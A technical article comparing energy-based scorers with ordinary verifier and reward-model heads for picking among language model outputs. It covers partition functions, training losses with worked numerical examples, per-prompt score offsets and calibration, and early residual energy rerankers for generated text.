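# Energy-based models as scorers of language model outputs, compared with ordinary classifier and reward heads

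## Energies, logits and reward heads

An energy-based model assigns a single number, the energy, to each combination of values its variables can take. A lower energy means the values fit together better. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) sets out the general framework, mostly for images, handwriting and speech. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) presents the framework in its current form and also covers selecting language model outputs.

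A language model can write many answers to one prompt, and a classifier or reward model is usually used to pick one of them. Since 2019, a smaller line of work has used energy-based models for the same job. Both kinds of scorer return one number per answer, so the first question is whether they differ at all, and the second is which is better.

### Picking one answer out of five

Suppose three pens cost 2 dollars and a language model is asked what 18 pens cost. The correct answer is 12 dollars. The model writes five solutions, which end in 27, 27, 27, 12 and 36. (The 27s come from turning the ratio upside down.) A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer, which here is 27. Best-of-N instead scores N sampled solutions with a second model and keeps the one that model ranks first. With these five solutions and a decent scorer, it returns 12.

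Neither method can return an answer that is missing from the pool. Oracle accuracy, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate in the pool, is therefore an upper limit on any selector's accuracy. This limit rises with N even if the scorer doesn't change, which is one reason to distrust comparisons between scorers that were given different numbers of samples.

A verifier is any model that scores whether a candidate answer is correct. The ordinary kind starts from a pretrained network, either a language model or an encoder (a network that reads the whole text at once instead of left to right). The prompt and the candidate go in together as one sequence of tokens. Layer by layer the network computes a vector for each token, and the vector that comes out of the top layer at one chosen position, often the last token, is the final hidden state h. A scalar head, a small layer with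 a weight vector w and a bias b, maps h to one number:

s = w·h + b

This number, the logit s, can take any value. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) maps it to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the answer is correct. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 1.5 becomes 0.82.

Such a verifier learns from solutions labeled 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. These outcome labels are easy to produce wherever an answer key exists, but as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they do not capture errors in the reasoning. A solution that reaches 12 dollars through two mistakes that cancel gets the same label as a sound one.

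Some reward heads score every token. In the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the default verifier made a prediction after each token of the solution, always with the same outcome label as the target. Lambert treats this per-token design as the standard "outcome reward model". To score a whole answer, the user has to pool the token scores by taking their mean, minimum or product. The choice of pooling rule is unrelated to energies, but it can change which candidate wins.

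A reward model usually has the same body and scalar head as a verifier, but it is trained on different data, so its score means something different. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the score r of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of such comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers, whereas a verifier's logit of zero means even odds.

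Bradley-Terry reward models and outcome reward models are not always easy to tell apart. Someone can train a model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, treating the correct one as preferred. Lambert counts the result as a Bradley-Terry reward model, even though its labels come from an answer key, and attributes much of the confusion about the term "outcome reward model" to a small set of papers that trained on such pairs.

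### Energies and the sum over all texts

E(x, y) denotes the energy of output y given prompt x, where lower is better. An energy-based model predicts the output with the lowest energy. LeCun and colleagues observe that this is easy when the set of outputs is small, since one can compute every energy and take the smallest, and hard when the set is something like all English sentences. Best-of-N makes the set small by having the language model generate a few texts, for example five, and the energy function scores only those.

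LeCun and colleagues also separate the kinds of question that an energy can answer. One can ask which output fits the input best, or which of two outputs fits better. One can ask whether a given output fits at all, which means comparing its energy with a threshold. Or one can ask for the probability of every output, and for that the energies have to go through the Boltzmann distribution (they call it the Gibbs distribution):

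p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum of exp(−E(x, y′)) over all possible outputs y′

Lowering an energy by 1 multiplies the numerator by e, about 2.7. The denominator Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Nobody can compute the partition function for text by direct summation because there are, as LeCun and colleagues put it in their tutorial slides, "too many bad answers". Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of only 40 tokens. Their partition function had 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸, and each term would need its own run of the network.

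Ordinary language models avoid this problem by normalising one token at a time. In a draft blog post, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) compares the number of terms this requires with the number needed to normalise over whole sequences. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of T tokens, a token-by-token model sums over V options at each of T positions, for a total of V × T terms. A model that scores whole sequences has to sum over V to the power T terms. With the figures from Deng and colleagues, the token-by-token total is about two million terms.

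None of this matters for choosing between answers to the same prompt. Divide the probability of one candidate by the probability of another:

p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x) = exp(E(x, y₂) − E(x, y₁))

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the ratio of two candidates' probabilities for the same prompt. The candidate with the lowest energy therefore has the highest probability. Dai and Du add that picking the lowest energy is a usable rule even when Z(x) is infinite and no probability distribution exists, provided that the energy has a minimum.

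The partition function cancels only when comparing answers to the same prompt. Different prompts have different partition functions, so the energies of their answers are not comparable unless training made them so. A system that has to decide when to abstain, or which of a thousand problems to send to a human, needs to compare energies across prompts.

### Renaming the logit

We can define an energy for the earlier verifier as E(x, y) = −s(x, y) without changing its weights or computation. The sigmoid always rises with s, so the answer with the highest probability of being correct has the highest logit and the lowest energy. Flipping the signs of w and b makes the head output E directly. A linear head can represent a function if and only if it can represent the negative of that function, so the "energy head" and the "classifier head" cover the same set of models. Miranda similarly notes that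 any neural network that maps a sequence to a number is a valid energy function, and that the architecture is a separate choice.

The same goes for reward models, with E = −r. Dai and Du describe selection by lowest energy as best-of-N with exactly this substitution. Even the Bradley-Terry formula turns out to be a Boltzmann distribution, one whose partition function runs over two candidates instead of all texts:

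exp(−E₁) / (exp(−E₁) + exp(−E₂)) = σ(E₂ − E₁) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The classifier's sigmoid also contains a partition function, but it sums over labels. If the label "correct" has energy −s and the label "incorrect" has energy 0, the Boltzmann distribution over the two labels gives "correct" a probability of exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1), which is σ(s). This is the two-class case of logistic regression, which Dai and Du treat as an energy-based model whose partition function has few enough terms to compute exactly. LeCun and colleagues used the same construction in 2006, except that their label Y is −1 or +1 and their energy is −Y times the classifier's output.

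So there are two senses in which a verifier "is" an energy-based model, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

| Scorer | Number per answer | Better answers score | Probability built from it | What the probability is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | logit s | higher | σ(s) | whether this answer is correct |
| Reward model | reward r | higher | σ(r₁ − r₂) | which of two answers a judge prefers |
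| Energy over texts | energy E | lower | exp(−E) / Z(x) | how likely this text is among all texts |

The probabilities in the last column do differ. If a prompt asks for a prime number below 100, there are 25 correct answers, and a good verifier should give each one a probability of being correct close to 1. A distribution over texts must sum to 1, so if the 25 correct answers have equal energies, none can get more than 4%. Training on outcome labels fits σ(s), which gives no reason to think that exp(s) / Z(x) describes how often anyone would write a given text. LeCun and colleagues say that the quality of such probabilities depends on how the energy was estimated from data, not on the formula that converts energies into probabilities.

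For best-of-N the distinction has no effect, and a formula in Dai and Du shows why. If ties never occur, the probability that best-of-N returns answer y is

N × π₀(y | x) × F(y)^(N−1)

where π₀ is the probability that the language model writes y in a single try, and F(y) is the share of the language model's own answers that score no higher than y. The score enters only through F, its rank among the alternatives. Replace s by σ(s), or by 10s, or flip the sign and take the minimum, and best-of-N returns the same answers. The formula also shows that a larger N leans harder on the scorer, including on its mistakes.

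The size of the scores does matter in a weighted vote, where each sample votes for its final answer with a weight that depends on its score. Dai and Du derive the weight exp(r/λ), where λ is a temperature that someone has to choose. Suppose the verifier gives logits of 0.2, 0 and −1 to three solutions ending in 27, 1.5 to one ending in 12, and −2 to one ending in 36. If each vote is weighted by σ(s), where s is the logit, 27 beats 12 by 1.32 to 0.82, but if the weight is exp(s), which is exp(−E) with λ = 1, 12 wins by 4.48 to 2.59. The exponential weight, which comes from reading the logit as an energy, picks the right answer in this made-up case, but with other numbers it would let a single overconfident mistake outvote three sound solutions.

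### Where an energy could still earn its keep

If the network and the ranking are the same, any advantage has to come from how people use the energy, in training or afterwards. Dai and Du acknowledge that their framework explains how methods relate but not which of them works better.

Energy-based models may differ from ordinary classifier and reward heads in their training loss. LeCun and colleagues distinguish the energy function, which is minimised during prediction, from the loss, which is minimised during training, and they compare many losses. Some of these can fail badly. For example, a loss that only lowers the energy of correct answers can give every answer the same energy, which makes ranking impossible. But the same losses could also be applied to a logit, since it is a scalar too. The open question is whether any energy loss beats ordinary cross-entropy when the network and the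 data are held fixed.

A more ambitious approach fits the Boltzmann distribution itself, using an approximation for Z(x), to produce a probability model over texts. Deng and colleagues multiply the language model's probability for a text by exp(−E) and normalise, so the energy function only has to represent a correction to the language model. LeCun and colleagues warned in 2006 that normalised models bring serious difficulties, and advised against them wherever an application doesn't need them. Reranking doesn't need them, so the extra work is worthwhile only if fitting a distribution over texts helps the network learn something useful for selection that correct/incorrect labels don't provide. Experiments can test whether it does.

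Energies can also be added. The sum of two energies corresponds to the product of the two unnormalised distributions, so an answer needs to do well on both to keep a low total. Dai and Du give the example of combining a correctness check with a score for style or safety. The sum can also include an exact test. Miranda describes the checker of Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, as an energy that is 0 for a valid proof and infinite for an invalid one. An infinite penalty needs no tuning, but someone has to choose weights for finite energies, because two separately trained energies have no common scale. LeCun and colleagues raised this problem, and Dai and Du still list it twenty years later. Logits can be added too, so the test for an energy model is whether its sums work better than a weighted sum of ordinary scores with equally careful weights.

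Miranda prefers to call −E a confidence score, and researchers have tried to estimate a model's confidence from its energies, or from the free energy, which is minus the log of the summed exponentials of a classifier's logits for one input. Confidence is mostly useful for comparisons across prompts, but without Z(x), an energy that ranks five answers to one prompt perfectly can still carry an arbitrary offset that varies between prompts. An ordinary verifier already provides σ(s) as a confidence estimate. Can an energy do better on inputs unlike the training data, where σ(s) may be close to 0 or 1 and still wrong?

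Search departs furthest from reranking. Instead of scoring finished answers, a system can change an answer step by step to lower its energy. Dai and Du distinguish two ways to use computation: more steps refine each candidate, while more restarts supply more candidates to compare, as in best-of-N. Refinement can reach answers that the language model never sampled, so the oracle accuracy of the original pool no longer limits the result. It also places far greater demands on the energy function. Text is discrete, so gradient descent needs a continuous representation of it, and the search will reach inputs unlike any training example. A low energy on such an input may reflect a better answer or an error in the scorer.

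## One set of scores under different training losses

A logit and an energy differ only in sign, so any loss that can train one can train the other. But losses differ in which properties of the scores they determine, and four made-up scores can illustrate most of these differences.

Suppose a language model writes four answers to one prompt. A and B are correct and have energies of −1.0 and 0.5. C and D are wrong and have energies of 0.0 and 2.0. Best-of-N returns the answer with the lowest energy, A, which is correct, but the scorer ranks C, a wrong answer, ahead of B, a correct one.

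### The losses in terms of E

Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for outcome labels, takes one answer at a time. Substituting s = −E gives

loss for a correct answer = log(1 + exp(E))

loss for a wrong answer = log(1 + exp(−E))

The derivative with respect to E is t − σ(−E), where t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it lowers the energy of correct answers and raises the energy of wrong ones. The magnitude of the derivative equals the probability that the verifier currently assigns to the wrong label.

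The Bradley-Terry loss takes a pair. If E₊ is the energy of the correct (or preferred) answer and E₋ that of the other,

loss = log(1 + exp(E₊ − E₋))

The derivative of the loss is σ(E₊ − E₋) with respect to the better answer's energy and −σ(E₊ − E₋) with respect to the worse answer's. Its magnitude is large when the pair is in the wrong order and close to zero when the better answer already has much lower energy.

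A listwise softmax loss takes the whole pool. Each candidate i gets a share

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ) / (the sum of exp(−Eⱼ) over the pool)

which is a Boltzmann distribution over the pool. The loss is the average of −log pᵢ over the n correct candidates. Its derivative is 1/n − pᵢ for a correct candidate and −pᵢ for a wrong one. With one correct and one wrong candidate, it becomes

−log [exp(−E₊) / (exp(−E₊) + exp(−E₋))] = log(1 + exp(E₊ − E₋))

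So the listwise loss on a pool of two is the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert describes another way to extend Bradley-Terry to more candidates, which the early Starling chat models used. Labelers rank all K answers, and the loss treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of K, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. This loss also reduces to Bradley-Terry when K is 2.

A margin ranking loss (or pairwise hinge loss) is

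loss = max(0, m + E₊ − E₋)

where m is the margin, the gap that counts as wide enough. While the gap is smaller than m, the derivatives are 1 and −1, however bad the pair is. Beyond m they are zero. The word "margin" also turns up inside the Bradley-Terry loss. According to Lambert, Llama 2's reward model used log(1 + exp(E₊ − E₋ + m)), with a larger m for pairs where the raters' preference was stronger. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing gains from it.

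Noise-contrastive estimation has a more ambitious aim, which is to fit the distribution exp(−E)/Z over all texts without computing Z. For each real text, the method draws K texts from a noise distribution q with known probabilities and trains a classifier to tell real from noise. If the model gives a text probability p, the text is real with probability p / (p + Kq). A text with p = 0.02 and q = 0.01 is therefore real with probability 2/3 when K is 1. In terms of E,

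P(real) = σ(−E(x, y) − γ − log(K × q(y)))

where γ stands in for log Z. The loss is then binary cross-entropy on the labels "real" and "noise", and its derivative with respect to E has the familiar form, t − P(real). *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) treats Z as one more trainable parameter, so that training yields the partition function as a by-product.

That works for a single distribution. With prompts there is a different Z(x) for each one, and Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, show that this matters. The classifier version recovers the right distribution if log Z(x) is the same for every prompt, or if the score is flexible enough to absorb it, but can fail otherwise. They also analyse a ranking version, which is the listwise softmax with each exp(−E) divided by q:

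loss = −log [(exp(−E₀) / q(y₀)) / (the sum of exp(−Eₖ) / q(yₖ) over k = 0 to K)]

Here y₀ is the real text and the other K are noise. If wₖ is the share of text k in that sum, the derivative is 1 − w₀ for the real text and −wₖ for each noise text. Any γ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so Z(x) can vary freely, and the method is consistent for any K ≥ 1. Ma and Collins recall that Mnih and Teh, who trained a language model with the classifier version in 2012, in principle needed one normalising parameter per word history. They set all of these parameters to zero and found that it worked, but had no justification for doing so.

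### Four candidates, then the same four shifted by 3

The pool contains four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313 for A against C, 0.049 for A against D, 0.974 for B against C and 0.201 for B against D, with a mean of 0.384. The cross-entropy is 0.313 for A, 0.974 for B, 0.693 for C and 0.127 for D, with a mean of 0.527.

Two of those numbers appear in both lists because C happens to have an energy of 0. Cross-entropy, unlike the pairwise loss, compares every answer with a fixed energy of 0. The cross-entropy of a correct answer equals its Bradley-Terry loss against an imaginary wrong answer with energy 0, and the cross-entropy of a wrong answer equals its loss against an imaginary correct one with energy 0.

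The listwise loss is 1.245. With two correct answers, it can't go below log 2, or 0.693, which it approaches when the correct answers have equal energies and the wrong ones have far higher energies. The margin loss with m = 1 averages 0.375, all of it from the pair B and C.

For each mean loss, the table gives minus the derivative with respect to each energy, which is the direction and relative size of the change that would reduce the loss. Backpropagation then uses these values to compute updates to the weights, which all four answers share.

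| Candidate | E | Cross-entropy | Bradley-Terry | Listwise softmax | Margin, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | −1.0 | −0.067 | −0.079 | +0.109 | 0 |
| B, correct | 0.5 | −0.156 | −0.201 | −0.364 | −0.250 |
| C, wrong | 0.0 | +0.125 | +0.223 | +0.224 | +0.250 |
| D, wrong | 2.0 | +0.030 | +0.057 | +0.030 | 0 |
| Sum | | −0.068 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the losses lower B's energy and raise C's. The listwise loss also raises A's energy, even though A is correct and already ranked first. This is because A holds 61% of the pool's total weight, and with two correct answers the loss is lowest when each holds half.

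The last row shows that the pushes from the three losses that compare candidates add up to zero (the listwise column is off by 0.001 because of rounding). These losses therefore spread the energies apart without any net push on their average, while cross-entropy does push on the average.

Adding 3 to every energy gives A, B, C and D energies of 2.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 5.0. The gaps stay the same, so the mean Bradley-Terry loss stays at 0.384, and the listwise and margin losses don't change either. The mean cross-entropy rises to 1.428, because the verifier now gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.12 and 0.03. Best-of-N still returns A. Among uniform shifts of the original energies, lowering them all by about 0.34 gives the lowest mean cross-entropy for this pool, 0.515.

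### The free constant

The shift was 3 in the worked pool, but it can differ for each prompt, such as 3 for this one, −40 for the next and 0.7 for the one after. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. Pairwise training therefore leaves one constant per prompt undetermined. The simplest case is the scalar head's bias b, which adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, so its gradient is exactly zero and it keeps its initial value.

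The loss does not determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. However, the network computes all its scores with the same weights, so these constants will vary with the prompt in some systematic way that depends on pretraining, initialisation and regularisation. They might even track difficulty, although nothing in the training data requires this.

A system might accept an answer when its energy is below 0. With cross-entropy, this rule means accepting an answer if it is more likely correct than not. With the pairwise loss, the system accepts A in the original pool and rejects everything in the shifted pool, though the two scorers have identical losses and rankings. Pairwise scores therefore need calibration, a further step that ties them to how often answers are correct, before one accept-or-reject threshold can be used across prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*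 (2026) also calls for a calibration layer before using such rewards for routing or safety gating.

The offsets are large in practice. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) reports that the median reward varied widely across 100 prompts, even though one model did all the scoring. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in answer quality, since hard prompts ought to have lower medians, but pairwise scores give no way to separate those differences from the offsets.

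A search model can rank documents well even when its scores are poor estimates of probability. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, trained the same three-layer network with different losses on Web30K, a search dataset with about 119 candidate documents per query. On NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality in the top ten places, cross-entropy scored 0.463 and the listwise softmax 0.458. When they passed the scores through a sigmoid and treated them as probabilities, the log-loss was 0.60 for cross-entropy and 23.77 for the softmax, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time.

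Platt scaling, one of several repairs, fits σ(a·s + b) to held-out labels. It takes little compute, but it uses the same a and b for every prompt. It can therefore correct a common offset and scale, but not offsets that differ between prompts.

One can also rank each answer against others to the same prompt. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, replace each reward with its percentile, the share of the language model's own answers to that prompt that would score lower. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* uses the Bradley-Terry probability of beating a fixed percentile of the prompt's rewards. Both methods remove c(x) and are useful for deciding whether to keep sampling. They don't measure whether an answer is right, since the highest-scoring answer gets a percentile near 100 even if all the prompt's answers are wrong. For scorers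 trained on outcomes, whose rewards are already comparable across prompts, Jacobson and colleagues note that converting rewards to percentiles optimises relative standing within each prompt instead of mean accuracy.

The remaining repairs add the missing information to the training data. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators reject every candidate and gives the option "none of these" a fixed reward of 0. In energy terms, this adds a dummy candidate with E = 0 to the softmax. Answers with energy below 0 are good enough to accept, by a standard that may vary with the prompt. With one candidate besides the dummy, the model reduces to the ordinary verifier. The other repair is to compare answers across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that no theory requires both answers in a pair to come from the same prompt.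 Pairing correct answers to some prompts with wrong answers to others constrains the prompts' offsets relative to each other. With enough such pairs, only one unknown constant remains for the whole dataset, and Platt scaling can fit it.

Selecting among outputs for the same prompt needs none of this, and neither does a vote weighted by exp(−E), since the offset c(x) multiplies every vote by the same factor. But c(x) can change the winner of a vote weighted by σ(−E), so that weighting is risky for a scorer trained on pairs.

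### What a perfect scorer would learn

Imagine unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Let η be the probability that answer y to prompt x is correct. The expected cross-entropy at y is lowest when σ(−E) = η, so that −E = log(η / (1 − η)), the log-odds that y is correct. Bayes' rule splits these log-odds in two:

−E(x, y) = log [p(y | x, correct) / p(y | x, wrong)] + log [ρ(x) / (1 − ρ(x))]

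The first term compares how often y appears among correct answers and among wrong ones. In the second term, ρ(x) is the share of answers to this prompt that are correct, so it measures how easy the prompt is and is the same for every candidate.

For example, suppose that 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones set up a certain equation, and that this is the only feature the scorer can detect. The ratio is 6, and its log is 1.79. On a hard prompt where 20 solutions in 100 are correct, 6 correct and 4 wrong solutions contain the equation, so a solution that contains it is correct with probability 0.6. The formula gives the same result: 1.79 plus the log-odds of 0.2, which is −1.39, is 0.41 after rounding, and σ(0.41) is 0.6. On an easy prompt where 90% of solutions are correct, the sum is 1.79 + 2.20 = 3.99, so a solution with the equation is correct with probability 0.98.

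For pairwise training, draw one answer from the correct ones and, independently, one from the wrong ones. Someone who sees the two answers y and y′ but not the labels has to weigh two explanations. Either y is the correct one, which has a weight of p(y | correct) × p(y′ | wrong), or y′ is, which has a weight of p(y′ | correct) × p(y | wrong). Write R(y) for the ratio p(y | x, correct) / p(y | x, wrong). Dividing the first weight by the sum of both gives

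P(y is the correct one) = σ(log R(y) − log R(y′))

The Bradley-Terry model predicts σ(E(y′) − E(y)) for the same event. The expected loss is lowest when the two agree for every pair, and that requires

−E(x, y) = log R(y) + c(x)

with c(x) arbitrary. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this result and note that the same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation. In the example, the pairwise score is 1.79 + c(x) on both the hard prompt and the easy one, and the prompt's difficulty is gone.

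The two ideal scorers therefore differ only by a term that is constant within a prompt, so they rank a prompt's candidates identically. In this limit, best-of-N returns the same answer with either training loss.

The result holds only if both answers in a pair come from the same prompt and the chosen and rejected answers are independent given that prompt. If pairs mix prompts, the target gains the prompt's log-odds, as with the cross-prompt repair above. Sampling many solutions, marking each with an answer key and pairing the correct ones with the wrong ones satisfies the independence assumption. Editing a wrong solution until it is right violates it, and Pukdee and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model for such pairs. When it is the wrong model, training converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model. In their synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in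 the predicted preference probabilities was 0.028 when the data fitted the model and 0.066 when they didn't.

The two distributions must also overlap. With an answer key they strictly don't, because the same text always gets the same label. A correct text never appears among the wrong ones, so R is infinite and both losses keep falling as the energies grow. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) reports the same problem for pairs where the chosen answer always has the higher true reward, since the loss has no finite minimum unless the scores are bounded. A perfect scorer would still put every correct answer above every wrong one. A real network cannot distinguish all texts, so some texts that it represents alike have different labels, and the ratio there is finite. How large the energies grow elsewhere depends on regularisation and on when training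 stops.

The margin (hinge) loss has no such guarantee. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, show that minimising the pairwise logistic loss, which Bradley-Terry uses, also maximises the AUC, the chance that a random correct item outscores a random wrong one. Minimising the hinge loss may not. Suppose three items have rising probabilities of being correct. With a margin of 1, the hinge loss for each pair on its own is lowest when the scores differ by exactly 1. All three pairs can't meet this condition, because if the first and second differ by 1 and the second and third differ by 1, the first and third differ by 2. Bradley-Terry avoids this conflict because its ideal gaps are differences in log-odds, so the first two gaps add up to the third. The hinge result is a worst-case result about noisy labels, and a margin loss may still rank well on a particular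 dataset.

The listwise loss has two different targets, depending on how the pool is formed. With one answer from the correct distribution and several independent ones from the wrong distribution, it is the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation without the division by q, and the target is again log R(y) + c(x). For a fixed pool with any number of correct answers, Bai and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when each candidate's share is proportional to its η. The score then tends to log η plus a constant, instead of the cross-entropy target log(η / (1 − η)). Both rise with η, so the ranking is the same, but adding the listwise loss to cross-entropy to get calibrated scores means training towards two incompatible targets. Bai and colleagues replace exp(s) with σ(s) in the shares, which lets both losses reach their minimum at the same scores. YouTube's search now uses this combination.

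Noise-contrastive estimation is the exception among the five. The log q term in its classifier accounts for the noise probability in the ratio, so the remaining energy tends to −log p(y | x), up to a constant. The lowest energy therefore goes to the text most common in the real data. If half of all correct solutions use one standard phrasing, that phrasing gets a lower energy than an equally correct but unusual solution. The residual model avoids this by using the language model as the noise, which turns the target back into a ratio.

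### What finite data change

The losses make different use of a limited number of examples. In the worked pool, the pair B and C supplies 56% of the total Bradley-Terry push, because it is the only pair in the wrong order. Cross-entropy weights each answer by its own error, regardless of the others. After the shift by 3, most of its push goes into lowering the energies of the correct answers to bring their probabilities to sensible values, though only one pair is out of order. A verifier therefore partly learns how hard each prompt is. The mathematics doesn't show whether this takes capacity away from ranking or teaches the network something useful about the problem.

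Pairwise training also gets no signal from a prompt whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. With four samples and a success rate of 90%, 66% of pools contain only correct answers. At a success rate of 5%, 81% contain only wrong ones. Drawing 16 samples lowers these figures to 19% and 44%. Cross-entropy uses all of these answers. The listwise loss is undefined when no answer is correct, and when all are correct it only makes their energies more similar. Two scorers given the same samples can therefore be trained on quite different amounts of data.

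Class imbalance affects cross-entropy more directly. If 95% of the answers are wrong and every logit starts near 0, the wrong answers contribute 19 times as much to the initial gradient as the correct ones. A common fix is to give the correct answers more weight. In the ideal limit, a weight of w adds log w to every logit, which shifts the threshold without changing the ranking. Each pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, but the number of pairs varies by prompt. Eight samples make 16 pairs if four are correct and only 7 if one is, so prompts of middling difficulty dominate the loss unless it is averaged within each prompt. Lambert describes a related problem with InstructGPT. People ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the resulting pairs into the dataset. The team then put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaged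 their losses.

The choice of wrong answers can change the scores that training aims for. Pukdee and colleagues derive the ideal reward for preference data in which the chosen answer is the best of N samples. If the rejected answer is an independent random sample, the ideal reward is log(P_best / P_base) + c(x), where P_base is the distribution of single samples and P_best is the distribution of the best answers. If the rejected answer is instead the worst of a separate N samples, the denominator becomes the distribution of those worst answers. Both rewards rank answers the same way but space them very differently. For N = 4 and an answer space with no ties and no single likely answer, the first reward puts an answer at the 90th percentile 1.8 above the median, and the median 4.8 above the 10th percentile. With the worst answer as the rejected one, both gaps are 6.6. Random negatives therefore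 compress the top of the scale, where best-of-N selection chooses between answers.

Wide gaps are easier to learn because a moderate error won't reverse the ranking, but data with only easy contrasts leave many comparisons untested. Pukdee and colleagues use the term connectivity for, roughly, how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter at test time. In a small synthetic experiment, they varied the rejected answers from very easy to very hard, and both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. For best-of-N data, they recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when labels are plentiful and generating the answers is the bottleneck.

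They also ran a test on real data. They trained a linear head on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings with the Bradley-Terry loss and 10,000 pairs, and changed only the source of the pairs. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, accuracy was 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF, 74.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% on SHP and 82.2% on UltraFeedback itself. Training on UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test set, but accuracy still varied by 4.4 points across the other three sources.

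## Early energy rerankers for generated text and translation

The recent line of work on energy scorers for text began in 2019 at Facebook AI Research. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake?*, trained networks to tell whether a person or a language model had written part of a passage, not whether the text was correct. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* then used the same kind of detector to improve the language model's own text, and Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) combined the two studies in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*. The idea was older, since Rosenfeld and others had added an exponential correction to a language model in 2001, and Wang and Ou had used the same form and training method for speech recognition in 2018, before large pretrained transformers were available.

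### A real-or-generated classifier

The model multiplies the language model's probability by a correction:

p(y | x) = p_LM(y | x) × exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

In the text-generation experiments, x is the first 120 tokens of a passage and y is the next 40. Training changes only the residual energy, E, and leaves the language model fixed.

For noise-contrastive estimation, the team used the language model itself as the noise distribution. With one noise text per real text, the probability that a given text is real is p / (p + p_LM). Substituting the formula for p, with Z(x) taken as 1, gives

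P(real) = p_LM exp(−E) / (p_LM exp(−E) + p_LM) = σ(−E)

The language model's probability cancels, leaving an ordinary classifier with logit −E, trained with binary cross-entropy on human text labeled 1 and generated text labeled 0. Training never computes Z(x) or p_LM. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that their detector loss and their energy loss are the same function after the substitution s = −E.

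A perfect classifier would output p_data / (p_data + p_LM), where p_data is the probability that a person continues the passage this way. Setting that equal to σ(−E) gives the ideal energy:

E(x, y) = log [p_LM(y | x) / p_data(y | x)]

If the language model writes a continuation twice as often as people do, the continuation's energy is log 2, or 0.69, and the factor exp(−E) halves its probability. If the model and people write it equally often, the energy is 0. With these energies, multiplying p_LM by exp(−E) gives exactly p_data, so Z(x) is 1. This result requires unlimited data, a flexible enough network, and a language model that gives some probability to everything people write. A trained network can't be relied on to learn these energies exactly, so the team still estimated Z(x) whenever it needed probabilities.

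If an ordinary verifier is trained to classify text as human-written or generated, instead of correct or wrong, with equal numbers of each, its ideal logit is the negative of this residual energy.

*Real or Fake?* reports similar findings with cross-entropy and with a margin ranking loss. Harder negatives helped slightly. On fiction, a small recurrent detector reached 82.9% accuracy with one random negative per real text, 84.2% with three, and 84.6% when it trained on whichever of the three had the lowest energy.

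### Ten thousand candidates for one continuation

Nobody can sample from the corrected distribution directly, so Deng and colleagues used importance resampling:

1. Draw n complete continuations from the language model.
2. Compute the energy of each one.
3. Pick one at random, with probability exp(−Eᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(−Eⱼ) over all n.

Suppose n is 4 and the energies are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The weights are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, so the continuations have probabilities of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Best-of-N would always return the first one. The weights leave out p_LM because texts that the language model writes often already appear often in the pool. The language model is both the noise in training and the proposal in sampling. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) treats the link between these roles in general terms.

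As the number of candidates n grows, the procedure approaches exact samples from the corrected distribution. The team used n = 10,000 and restricted the language model to its ten most likely tokens at each step, because unrestricted sampling gave poor text. With this restriction, the procedure no longer approaches exact samples. Each 40-token continuation requires generating 400,000 tokens and running the energy network 10,000 times.

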